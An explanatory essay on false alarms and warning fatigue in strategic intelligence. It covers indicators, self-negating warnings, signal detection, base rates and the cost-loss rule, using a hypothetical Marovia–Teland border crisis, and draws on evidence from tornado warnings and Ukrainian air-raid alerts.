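# False alarms, warning fatigue and self-negating warnings in strategic intelligence

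## Strategic warning and the kinds of false alarm

Strategic warning is a judgment that an attack or other grave threat is probable, given to a country's leaders early enough for them to take countermeasures. Intelligence services make the judgment, and heads of government, ministers and senior commanders decide what to do about it. Often the expected attack does not come, and people conclude that the service raised a false alarm. They may be right, but the other side may only have postponed the attack, or the warning may have prevented it. These cases can look identical from outside.

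According to *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011, Britain assigns warning to a Cabinet Office staff, and NATO has its own Intelligence Warning System. The American effort goes back to the first years of the Cold War. North Korea's attack on South Korea in June 1950 largely surprised American intelligence, and within weeks an interagency group, soon called the Watch Committee, was meeting every week to look for signs of further attacks. Cynthia Grabo, a senior researcher and writer for the committee throughout its 25 years, became one of the most influential authors on the subject. Her short introduction to the field, *Warning Intelligence* (1987), treats it as an axiom that a warning is useless if it stays in the analyst's head. The leader has to receive it, know that it is a warning, and trust the source enough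 to act.

### Indicators

An indicator is an observable activity that tends to precede an attack, such as moving ammunition forward, calling up reservists or requisitioning transport. From about 1948 American agencies compiled lists of indicators based on historical precedent, what they knew of an opponent's military doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. Collectors and analysts then watched for the items on the list.

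Ticking items off a list does not produce a warning, because most of them have innocent explanations. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) gives the example of an army that issues new cards to its reservists. The army may be preparing to call them up, either for war or for routine refresher training, or it may only have changed its paperwork. An offer to negotiate is just as hard to interpret, since it can be a real attempt to avoid war or a way to gain time.

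Indicators also appear at no fixed interval before an attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a condensed version of the handbook, says that some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May. One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May and then had to return it. An analyst who concluded from these signs in May that an invasion was days away would have seemed wrong for three months.

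Grabo still thought a large build-up was the best single evidence of intent, because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. This is only a probability, so analysts who rely on it can still make honest mistakes.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way or about to begin. It can come from a radar operator who sees incoming aircraft or a front-line unit that hears engines. It helps the commander on the spot, but it leaves almost no time to move forces and none for a cabinet to deliberate. Strategic warning can come weeks or months ahead. Grabo's handbook defines it by the recognition that an attack is probable, whether or not it is imminent. An intelligence service can therefore give sound strategic warning with no idea when the attack will come.

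Writers have never agreed on how to define strategic warning. The American military dictionary that Grabo quotes defined it as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", whereas some of the writers Proctor (2023) reviewed in *(Re)defining Warning* separate strategic from tactical warning by time, with "months to years" for strategic and "days to weeks" for tactical. Others separate the two by the breadth of the threat or the rank of the recipient. Jack Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguished them by breadth, using tactical warning for a specific incident and strategic warning for a change in the general level or character of danger. Proctor (2024) later proposed, in *The Warning Renaissance*, dropping both terms because they cause more confusion than they remove.

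Grabo's sense is more useful for studying false alarms because it covers judgments that later events can at least appear to refute, such as the judgment that a particular neighbour will probably attack. A statement that the general danger has risen does not specify an event, so the absence of one can hardly count against it.

Timing makes this worse. John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning quoted by Proctor, said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." But if a service warns very early, the public waits a long time while nothing happens.

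### The four outcomes

Either a service warns or it does not, and either the attack comes or it does not. That gives four combinations.

| | The attack comes | No attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| **The service warned** | Correct warning | Apparent false alarm |
| **The service did not warn** | Missed warning | Correct silence |

Correct silence is by far the most common outcome. Analysts judge every day that most countries will go on doing what they did the day before, and they get no credit for these judgments even though they are nearly always right.

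A missed warning is an event that happened without a warning that would have justified action. By this definition, a phrase deep inside a long factual paper does not count as a warning if a busy minister never reached it. Grabo observes that after a disaster, agencies like to comb their old publications for ominous phrases and present them as proof that they gave notice.

Even a correct warning may achieve nothing. In mid-November 1950, about ten days before the main Chinese offensive in Korea, the American interagency committee judged that major Chinese intervention there was likely. Grabo calls this a substantial warning, though it could have been clearer and louder. The American-led advance towards the Chinese border continued anyway.

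Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and proposes grading each one separately on the quality of the analysis, how well it was communicated, and how receptive leaders were. By those measures a warning can succeed even if the attack goes ahead, as Ikani says the American warnings did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The objection is fair. The table also treats a service as if it warned only once, when it usually issues a series of reports that become more or less firm over time. But leaders and newspapers do judge warnings in roughly this crude way, and the top-right box misleads them most.

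### Six reasons why nothing happened

In a hypothetical case, Marovia and its smaller neighbour Teland dispute their border. In early September Marovia moves four divisions towards the border, brings ammunition forward and calls up reservists. On 10 September Teland's intelligence service warns the cabinet of an attack. The cabinet announces that it has received a warning, keeps the text secret, mobilises 50,000 reservists and sends two extra brigades to the border. No attack comes. By the end of October the Marovian divisions are back in barracks, Teland's reservists are back at work, and journalists at a newspaper in Teland's capital are asking what the mobilisation was for.

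An apparent false alarm is any case in which a warning was given and the event did not happen. At least six different sequences of events can produce one.

Marovia may never have intended to attack. It may have been holding a large exercise, or trying to look strong before talks on the border, and its troops would have gone home whatever Teland did. In that case, the warning was a false alarm in the strict sense, which is a warning of an event that was not going to happen, whatever the response. The analysts were not necessarily careless, since the kind of build-up they saw often does precede an attack.

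Or Marovia did plan to attack, but postponed it until March because autumn rain had turned the ground to mud. The service judged the intention correctly, though if it named September it got the month wrong, and its warning will look completely mistaken all winter.

Marovia may instead have cancelled the attack for reasons unrelated to Teland's two brigades. In this case, its leaders had decided to attack but dropped the plan when a banking crisis broke out at home. This case is hard to classify under the definition. The warning accurately described what Marovia was planning on 10 September, but as a forecast it was a false alarm, because no attack was coming whatever Teland did. The plan is relevant to judging the analysts' skill, and the banking crisis is relevant to judging whether the mobilisation was necessary.

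In a fourth history, the warning led Teland to mobilise. The Marovian general staff counted Teland's new brigades and advised against attacking, which prevented the attack. This is a self-negating warning, one whose recipients act on it and thereby prevent the event it predicted. It is the only one of the six histories in which the mobilisation kept the peace that autumn, but the newspaper asks the same question in all six.

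Marovia may also have planted the signs, by sending the divisions where Teland would see them and having a double agent pass on a date. In that case, Teland's warning was again a false alarm in the strict sense, but Marovia caused it, perhaps to drain Teland's budget or weaken its trust in the next warning. Grabo counts a planted date among the simplest ruses. In the year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular day. She suspected, but could not prove, that North Korean or Soviet intelligence had planted most or all of these reports.

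Lastly, the secret text may never have called the attack probable. Suppose it put the chance at one in ten, and the cabinet decided that was too high to ignore. If the service judges such chances well, about nine in ten of these warnings will be followed by no attack. One quiet autumn would therefore be the likely outcome, and it would be almost no evidence for or against the estimate. This explanation is compatible with any of the other five, since it concerns what the warning claimed rather than what Marovia was doing.

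Telling these histories apart would require the minutes of the Marovian general staff or a defector willing to talk, because Teland's own files don't contain the answer. Even professionals with full access to the intelligence face this difficulty. Grabo advises analysts to learn their indicators, where possible, from crises that ended in war, because after a crisis that fades away some doubt always remains about which movements were real preparations. A threat may also have been real even though the crisis was settled peacefully. The United States never attacked the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962, but by Grabo's account the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles because it correctly judged that an attack was likely.

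The number of apparent false alarms is therefore an upper limit on the number of actual false alarms, and may be far above it. The same uncertainty also makes it hard to prove bad analysts wrong. A service that warned of attacks nobody had planned could claim each quiet month as a success for deterrence, and Teland's newspaper could not disprove it. The claim is credible only if evidence from the other side supports it.

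### Lies and worst cases

The trouble that false alarms cause is usually named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who cries "wolf" for amusement, until the villagers stop coming and a real wolf eats the sheep. Unlike the boy, who is lying, an analyst who raises a false alarm believes the warning and usually has evidence for it. This affects the remedy, because a government can dismiss a liar, but if it dismisses everyone who was honestly mistaken about an uncertain matter, it will soon have nobody left who is willing to warn.

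The fable is also misleading because the villagers can see for themselves that there is no wolf, whereas governments can rarely confirm that there was no threat. If a real wolf had heard the villagers coming and retreated, they would still have called the boy a liar.

Worst-case analysis is a different practice, in which the analyst reports the most dangerous reading of the evidence without assessing how likely it is. Some people in Grabo's day thought this was the purpose of warning staffs. Grabo calls the idea totally erroneous and says that a service which constantly presented the worst interpretation would be guilty of "crying wolf" and would lose all credibility. Its reports would not help leaders recognize when danger had increased, because they would be just as alarming in safe periods.

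Analysts can still warn of unlikely disasters. Grabo thinks that if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 percent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet. A commander could have weighed that estimate against the drawbacks of moving the ships. A warning that Japan "could attack" would have helped less, because it was true on any day that year.

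### Why successes go unnoticed

Grabo writes that "a non-event attracts no attention" and that a government can rarely prove that a forecast helped it to avert a disaster. A missed warning is followed by visible damage and usually an official inquiry, while a successful one leaves little to see except the cost of mobilisation. Ikani quotes McCarthy, who wrote in 1994 that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms." The Marovian case shows why "most" is hard to verify, but a successful warning can look like a false alarm wherever a response can change the opponent's mind.

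Secrecy also hides some successes. In the week between the discovery of missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy's speech announcing it, American intelligence could not mention the missiles even in its usual classified publications. Ikani notes that successes often stay classified and that scholars have mostly studied single cases of failure. The published record is therefore a poor sample of how warning normally goes. It does include some successes, such as the American effort, cited by Davis, that defused war preparations between India and Pakistan in the early 1990s.

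Officials also draw on a lopsided sample of past warnings. Davis writes that they remember the ones that proved "false or aborted positives", a category that combines mistaken warnings with warnings of attacks that were interrupted, and that this makes them slower to act on the next one. He would rather judge warning by the damage it prevents or limits than by how often its predictions come true, and he compares the government to a homeowner who pays for outdoor lighting and good locks. Some burglars will see the lights and leave without the homeowner ever knowing, but the homeowner still has to pay the bills and may be mocked by the rest of the household for the locks.

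## How likely an attack must be before a warning is worth acting on

In one of the Marovian histories, Teland's cabinet mobilised although its intelligence service put the chance of attack at one in ten. To decide whether one in ten was enough, the cabinet needed an alarm threshold, the probability above which someone issues a warning or acts on it. For most attacks, this threshold should be far below 50 percent, even though that means warning or acting when an attack is less likely than not.

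### Overlapping evidence

Suppose Teland's service scores each month's evidence about Marovia from 0 to 100, with points for signs such as troop movements, ammunition and call-ups. Months in which Marovia is preparing to attack tend to score higher than quiet months, but the scores overlap. A large autumn exercise may reach 70, while a well-hidden attack may reach only 40. If the service sounds the alarm only at 75 or above, it will ignore the exercise but miss the attack. Lowering the cut-off to 35 would catch the attack but also raise a false alarm over the exercise. With a cut-off of 50, the service would raise the false alarm and still miss the attack.

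Signal detection theory deals with this problem. It grew out of efforts to detect aircraft by radar in the Second World War, and McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends it for scoring intelligence analysts. Its main attraction is that it separates how well analysts can tell attack months from quiet ones from where they have put the cut-off. The usual measure of the analysts' ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

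d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A service that guesses will sound the alarm in the same percentage of attack months as quiet months, so its d′ is zero. One that sounds it in 90 percent of attack months and 10 percent of quiet months has a d′ of about 2.6. Lowering the cut-off raises both percentages and leaves d′ unchanged. To miss fewer attacks and also raise fewer false alarms, the service needs better evidence or better analysis, such as an agent on the Marovian general staff who knows whether the exercise is cover for an attack.

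McClelland suspects that people move their cut-offs after a painful mistake. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS Stark, whose crew had tracked the jet without judging it hostile, and killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, also in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made American captains readier to fire. Two incidents cannot establish that, but in laboratory experiments people do shift their cut-offs when experimenters change the consequences of each kind of error.

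### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable periods. Suppose Marovia will attack in 2 percent of months unless Teland reacts. Out of 1,000 months, 20 are attack months and 980 are quiet. If the service detects 90 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the quiet months, it catches 18 attacks and raises 98 false alarms. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 15.5 percent, are real.

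These alarms are still informative, because each one raises the chance of attack from 2 percent to 15.5 percent, while a month without one lowers it to about 0.2 percent. But a minister would be badly wrong to conclude that, because the service detects 90 percent of attacks, its latest alarm is 90 percent likely to be right.

Some writers use "false-alarm rate" for the share of quiet months with an alarm (10 percent here), and others use it for the share of alarms that are false (84.5 percent here). Shares close to the second figure occur in practice. Almost 80 percent of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

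The table gives the results for the same service at three cut-offs, assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and then for a service with better evidence.

| | Attacks caught, out of 20 | False alarms in 980 quiet months | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict cut-off** | 14 | 20 | 41% |
| **Middle cut-off** | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| **Lenient cut-off** | 19 | 176 | 10% |
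| **Better evidence** | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The bottom row uses the figures from McClelland's example of a company drug test that catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-users. McClelland calls that accuracy extraordinary, well beyond what radiologists achieve with mammograms. An intelligence service watching a secretive opponent is unlikely to do better, so however good its analysts are, it should expect most of its alarms about rare attacks to be false.

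An intelligence service could avoid false alarms altogether by never warning. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right about 96 percent of the time, but his d′, which measures how well forecasts distinguish years when war came from years when it didn't, was zero because his forecast never changed.

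### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability of attack and L the loss that an attack would cause. If Teland does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it mobilises, it pays a cost C whether or not Marovia attacks. Mobilising averts only a share q of the loss, so Teland still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − q) × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

C + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

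p × q × L > C

The alarm threshold is therefore C / (q × L). Suppose a mobilisation costs $200 million, an attack on an unprepared Teland would cost $10 billion, and mobilising in time would avert 40 percent of that loss. Then q × L is $4 billion, and the threshold is 5 percent. If an alarm has a 15.5 percent chance of being real, mobilising costs $200 million and averts an expected loss of about $620 million, so Teland should mobilise even though the alarm is probably false.

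Meteorologists have long used a simpler version in which acting averts the whole loss. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's village. When six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each causes a $600 loss. The boy should therefore call the villagers whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10 percent likely. An honest boy who followed this rule might be wrong up to nine times in ten, yet the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

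Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse for the villagers than turning out for nothing, then up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one wolf. The arithmetic is right, since 100 trips are together as bad as losing the flock. But the argument holds only if the villagers still come after 99 wasted trips and then save every sheep. If they save only half the flock, the limit falls to 49.

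Grabo judged that the United States would have dispersed its fleet if it had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at 10 percent. This fits the rule too, because the Navy would have risked some disruption to protect a large part of its Pacific strength. Her judgment is a guess about what commanders would have done, but it implies a threshold far below 50 percent.

The rule has to hold for the weakest evidence that sets off an alarm, because the average across all alarms can mislead a cabinet. In the table, moving from the middle to the lenient cut-off catches one more attack and raises 78 more false alarms. Those 79 extra mobilisations would cost Teland $15.8 billion and avert $4 billion of damage. But 10 percent of all alarms at the lenient cut-off are real, double the 5 percent threshold, so a minister who looked only at the average would approve the change.

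This is a good reason for the service to give the cabinet a probability each time. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a warning without a probability has made assumptions about the users' costs and losses, which the users usually know better than the forecaster does. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people decided better with probabilities than with a single best guess, but still fell short of the best possible result.

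### Cheap and reversible responses

Mobilisation is rarely the only option. Teland could spend $10 million to cancel leave, disperse its aircraft and move ammunition out of depots near the border. If these steps averted 10 percent of the loss ($1 billion), they would be worth taking if the probability of attack were above 1 percent.

At a 2 percent chance of attack, the cheap steps bring an expected gain of $10 million, while mobilising brings an expected loss of $120 million. At 15.5 percent, mobilising is better by a wide margin. The two options are equal at about 6.3 percent, so the cabinet should take the cheap steps between 1 and 6.3 percent and mobilise above that. Without the cheap option, the threshold for mobilising would be slightly lower, at 5 percent. It rises because the cheap steps already provide part of the benefit, and mobilising is worthwhile only if the additional benefit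 exceeds the additional cost.

A response costs less than it first appears to if the cabinet can reverse it. If Teland can learn within a week whether the alarm was false, and can then send the reservists home after spending only $50 million, the threshold for mobilising falls from 5 percent to a little over 1 percent. But if the opponent can postpone an attack and keep its troops at the border, Teland has to keep paying for the mobilisation until the uncertainty ends.

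C also includes the embarrassment of having acted for nothing, which governments can reduce without spending money. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recommends that senior leaders defend subordinates who acted prudently on sound intelligence, even when the feared event did not happen.

### When a response adds to the danger

So far, this section has considered only the financial cost of an unnecessary mobilisation. Grabo warns that if the opponent has not yet decided to attack, a large mobilisation may deter it, but may also provoke a pre-emptive strike or start a series of moves and countermoves that ends in a war neither side wanted.

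Suppose Teland's mobilisation has a 2 percent chance of provoking a war that Marovia had not planned. Teland would be ready for that war, so it would cost $6 billion rather than $10 billion. Including this risk raises the threshold from 5 percent to just under 8 percent. If the chance of provocation is 10 percent, the threshold rises above 17 percent, and the alarm that clearly justified mobilising no longer does. Few cabinets could say whether the chance is nearer 2 or 10 percent. The cheap steps may avoid this problem, because an army that moves ammunition away from a border looks less ready to cross it.

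In a nuclear crisis, the burden of an alert hardly matters compared with the loss on either side. An alert is worthwhile if it prevents more wars than it causes, and Grabo accepts that fear of provoking a nuclear war could outweigh fear of a surprise attack. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. A country with such forces loses less by waiting, so an attack must be more likely to justify reacting at once.

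A very large L also makes the rule harder to use. If an attack on Teland would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the threshold for mobilising falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If an attack would destroy a city, almost any probability is enough to justify acting. Grabo accepts this in one case, arguing that even tenuous evidence of a terrorist group preparing to detonate a nuclear weapon in an American city would call for action. That seems right for a single report. But services receive many tenuous reports, and if all of them are above the threshold, the rule doesn't help in choosing among them. There are also too few comparable cases for anyone to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. At such low probabilities, the sensible course is usually an inexpensive response, starting with an effort to find out more.

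The rule also assumes that the same people in Teland would bear the burden of mobilising and the damage from an attack. But the border towns would suffer most of the damage, while employers across the country would lose workers to the mobilisation. People in the towns may therefore reasonably want an alarm that people elsewhere would rather ignore.

### The cost of lost credibility

Each false alarm may also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Let K be the future loss that one false alarm causes in this way. Teland pays it only when the alarm is false, so the condition for acting becomes

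p × q × L > C + (1 − p) × K

and the threshold becomes (C + K) ÷ (q × L + K).

Suppose a false alarm makes Teland 5 percentage points less likely to respond to the next real warning, and a response to that warning would avert $4 billion. Then K is $200 million, and the threshold for mobilising rises from 5 percent to 9.5 percent. If the drop is 25 points, K is $1 billion and the threshold is 24 percent. For an alarm with a 15.5 percent chance of being real, the decision changes when the drop reaches about 12 points. (These figures leave out the risk of provocation, which would push the threshold higher still.)

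Even this understates the cost, because Teland could also lose credibility for a warning that saved it.

Nobody has measured K for strategic warning, but it can be substantial in other fields. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false tornado warnings in the United States was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. K can also vary. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a University College London briefing note (Mackie 2023), says that people who understand why a false alarm happened are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning. A cabinet that explains its reasons may therefore be able to keep a lower threshold than one that keeps them secret.

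Roulston and Smith built credibility into the weather version of the rule by assuming that fewer users comply when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In one case, acting costs 1 percent of the loss it averts, so the ordinary threshold would be 1 percent, but only about 40 percent of users would comply with warnings issued at that threshold. The best threshold is about 30 percent, at which almost 80 percent would comply, and using it cuts the expected cost by more than half. In their simplest model, where compliance is directly proportional to the threshold, the best threshold is about 58 percent when acting is cheap. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for early warnings of severe weather.

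These results give only weak support for limiting warnings to near-certain attacks, because the large gains appear only when confident forecasts are fairly common and users are moderately impatient. When events are rare and users are very impatient, a higher threshold cuts costs by less than 5 percent, because the near-certain forecasts such users want almost never come. Strategic attack is probably closer to this case. Roulston and Smith also chose their compliance curves for illustration, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood.

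Where lost credibility matters, the cabinet should consider it when deciding what to do and announce, but the intelligence service should not let it change the estimate. If the service reports a 15 percent chance of attack as 5 percent to protect its reputation, ministers cannot weigh the danger for themselves.

### Acting in doubt

After a damaging surprise, governments often try to become more sensitive to threats. Betts counts worst-case analysis among the popular remedies that are impractical or create new problems while solving old ones. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, summarises an objection close to Grabo's, that analysts who treat every threat as genuine make people less sensitive to the real ones. Greater sensitivity picks up more noise along with the signal. Teland's cabinet would hear an alarm about once every 29 months at the strict cut-off and about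 once every five months at the lenient one, where nine out of ten alarms would be false.

Handel (1977), by contrast, concludes in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that when a surprise attack is in doubt it is always safer to mobilise, even at very high cost, and especially for a vulnerable state such as Israel, which Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. The rule supports this advice for Israel, which relied on reservists and could lose a great deal very quickly, so both q and L were large. "Always" is too strong for countries in general, because a government can be in doubt when an attack is 1 percent likely as well as when it is 40 percent likely.

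Handel also requires that soldiers and officials stay alert through frequent mobilisations, and that analysts develop elaborate criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, such as the behaviour of foreign advisers or simultaneous mobilisation in several enemy countries. Better criteria would raise d′, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. Staying alert by resolve alone is much harder. Handel's advice to plan for an attack without warning is safer, since it reduces the loss when the other measures fail.

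In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) criticizes the habit of waiting for proof before acting. In a planning session she sat in on, American officers tried for more than 90 minutes to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. She wants military plans to start from ambiguous warning, such as an opponent's posture and readiness to begin a war. In 1973 Israel expected 48 hours of clear warning, enough time to call up its reserves, but did not order a partial call-up until the morning of the attack.

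Pearl Harbor is her other main case. The Navy issued a war warning on 27 November 1941, but the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, waited for clearer information. Navy analysts there expected Japan to strike Malaya. A low threshold for dispersing the fleet would have helped little because the people applying it thought an attack on Hawaii was so unlikely.

The cost-loss rule helps explain when waiting is a mistake. As evidence accumulates, the probability of attack (p) becomes clearer, but the share of the loss that mobilising would avert (q) falls because there is less time to prepare. If Teland waits until it is certain that Marovia will attack, it avoids paying for an unnecessary mobilisation, but by then mobilising may avert only 5 percent of the loss instead of 40. With a 15.5 percent chance of attack, and leaving aside provocation and credibility, mobilising now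 has an expected net benefit of about $420 million, against about $47 million for waiting. If a late mobilisation could still avert 30 percent of the loss, waiting would be slightly better.

Copple's argument is therefore strongest for countries that need days or weeks to get ready. She also considers only attacks that took place, and leaves out the ambiguous warnings that came to nothing. A government that followed her advice would have to pay for responding to those warnings too.

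## Why repeated warnings lose their effect

Warning fatigue is a weaker response to warnings after repeated alerts, whatever the cause. Its best-known form is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less because they have lost belief in the source. But people can also fully believe a tenth warning and still do less about it than they did about the first, and in that case restoring belief will not help.

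Suppose Marovia's manoeuvres set off an alarm in Teland every few months, and no attack follows. One minister concludes that the intelligence service is bad at its job. This is the cry-wolf effect, and it may be reasonable. Another trusts the service as much as ever but no longer feels urgency when a warning arrives. This is habituation, the fading of a reaction to a repeated signal, and accurate warnings can cause it too. Responding to warnings also uses up money and patience. Reservists lose wages, employers stop cooperating and tired soldiers make mistakes, so each mobilisation is a greater burden than the last, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger. Finally, a prime minister who cancelled a state visit in March for an attack that never came may hesitate to cancel another in June for fear of looking foolish again, even if sure that the threat is real.

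These causes should produce different patterns. Trust should fall most where most alarms have been false, and an accurate warning should restore some of it. Habituation should increase with the number of alerts, true or false, and fade after a period without them. Exhaustion should increase with the time and money people have spent responding, and embarrassment should depend on who saw the false alarm.

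### When losing trust is reasonable

Suppose a cabinet has a new source and cannot tell whether it is good or poor. Half of a good source's warnings come true, against 5 percent of a poor one's, and the cabinet considers the two equally likely. The chance that the first warning is true is

½ × 50% + ½ × 5% = 27.5%

Three warnings then come to nothing. A good source would have such a run 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³) and a poor one about 85.7 percent of the time (0.95³). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the source is good falls from 50 percent to 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 85.7), or about 12.7 percent. The chance that the fourth warning is true is therefore

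12.7% × 50% + 87.3% × 5% ≈ 10.7%

The fourth warning is about three-fifths less likely to be true than the first, even though nobody has made a mistake. Whether the cabinet should still act depends on its alarm threshold. At a threshold of 1 percent, as for Teland's cheap steps of cancelling leave and dispersing aircraft, ignoring the fourth warning is an error. It would still be an error after 30 non-events, because even a source known to be poor is right 5 percent of the time. At a threshold of 15 percent, the cabinet should act on the first two warnings, which have a 27.5 and a 20.5 percent chance of being true, but not on the third, which has a 14.8 percent chance. Aesop's villagers had good reason to trust the boy less, but they were wrong to act as if there were no chance of a wolf.

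If the fourth warning comes true, the chance that the fifth will too jumps to about 32 percent, higher than the cabinet's starting estimate, because a poor source is seldom right.

The calculation also assumes that responding to a warning cannot prevent the attack. If responding prevents half of the attacks that would otherwise happen, a quiet month is weaker evidence against the source. After three quiet months, the chance that the fourth warning describes a real threat is then 19 percent instead of 10.7 percent.

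How much a false alarm should reduce trust in a source also depends on what the source claimed. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online essay, a boy honestly puts the chance of a wolf at 5 percent, and the villagers give up on him after two quiet days, though two such days are almost no evidence against him. One reader objected that a boy who shouts that the wolf is already here whenever he thinks the chance is 5 percent is more like an oversensitive car alarm, which everyone sensibly ignores. A source that states the odds can still lose credibility after enough quiet days, because if the chance really were 5 percent each day, ninety quiet days in a row would happen only about once in a hundred times.

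### Cancelled threats in the laboratory

Psychologists usually trace the research on false alarms to Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) collected his laboratory experiments. Breznitz threatened volunteers with pain, cancelled the threat, and then made a second, similar one. The volunteers were less afraid the second time. In some versions he varied how likely the pain was, and in others how late the cancellation came.

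The experiments show that a single cancelled threat can weaken people's reaction to the next one. They are less helpful in explaining why, since a volunteer may be calmer because the experimenter has lost credibility or because waiting for pain is easier the second time. Fear is also a doubtful measure of whether people will act. Researchers at UC Irvine (2019) found that many people stayed anxious for days after officials said that a 2018 missile alert in Hawaii was false. In Carnation, a town in Washington State where a dam-failure siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that another alarm would probably give her a "rush of panic" but that she would wait to find out whether it was real. She still feared the alarm although she no longer trusted it, which is the reverse of habituation.

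### Tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are the best natural test, because about three-quarters of them are false and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* linked false warnings to more deaths, and also found that expected injuries rose 14 to 32 percent with each one-standard-deviation rise in the false share. The effect was about as large as that of issuing warnings earlier. The study counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone took shelter, so the link to behaviour is an inference.

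For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and completed 804 interviews. By the study's coefficients, when the share of false warnings in a county was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower, after allowing for the number of tornadoes, family circumstances and trust in local forecasters. Only 11 percent of the households they called took part, however, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

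One finding from the same interviews fits badly with the cry-wolf explanation. Almost 65 percent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. The official record predicted what people did, but their own ratings did not. False alarms may affect people even if they don't keep count. Counties with many false warnings may also differ in some other way, such as having fewer solid buildings to shelter in.

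A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. It drew on four online surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter, possibly because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more care. Despite the large sample, the study had limited contrast in false alarm rates, since the average share of false warnings in respondents' counties was about 87 percent, and for some 30 percent of respondents it was 100 percent.

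Research on hurricanes and floods has mostly found little or no cry-wolf effect, according to the review in Trainor and colleagues' paper. Most people who evacuate for a hurricane that misses them say or show that they would evacuate again. The weather studies suggest that false alarms probably have a modest effect on public response and are unlikely to make it collapse. They also give no reason to think that forecasters could gain trust simply by warning less, since other work reviewed by Lim and colleagues found that missed tornadoes also lower trust in the National Weather Service.

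### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukrainians received air-raid alerts by siren and through a phone app. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million phones to measure, minute by minute, how far people moved after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September. At first people responded strongly within minutes, but by late summer they responded much less.

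The phones' altitude readings suggest that fewer people were going underground after alerts. Altitude dropped after an alert in the spring but hardly at all by the summer. Having a good cellar nearby could explain some of the decline in how far people moved, but people using one would still have gone down to it. People hadn't merely switched to sheltering indoors between two walls either, since phones that were away from home or on the move showed the same decline.

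The researchers then tested the cry-wolf explanation by comparing places where many recent alerts had been false with places where few had. The response fell just as much in both. It fell most where people had spent the most time under alert during the previous three weeks. The difference linked to time under alert was absent in March and April and grew as the war went on.

This is the best evidence available that people can tire of warnings without losing trust in them, though it does not rule out lost trust. The comparison used false-alarm rates over the previous 3, 7 or 14 days, but people may have judged the alerts by older experience or by what they heard from other cities. The data also cannot separate habituation from exhaustion, because a long alert both repeats the signal and keeps people awake. Someone who had sat in a cellar 40 times might also have concluded, correctly and without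 fatigue or distrust, that an alert for a whole region meant very little danger at one address.

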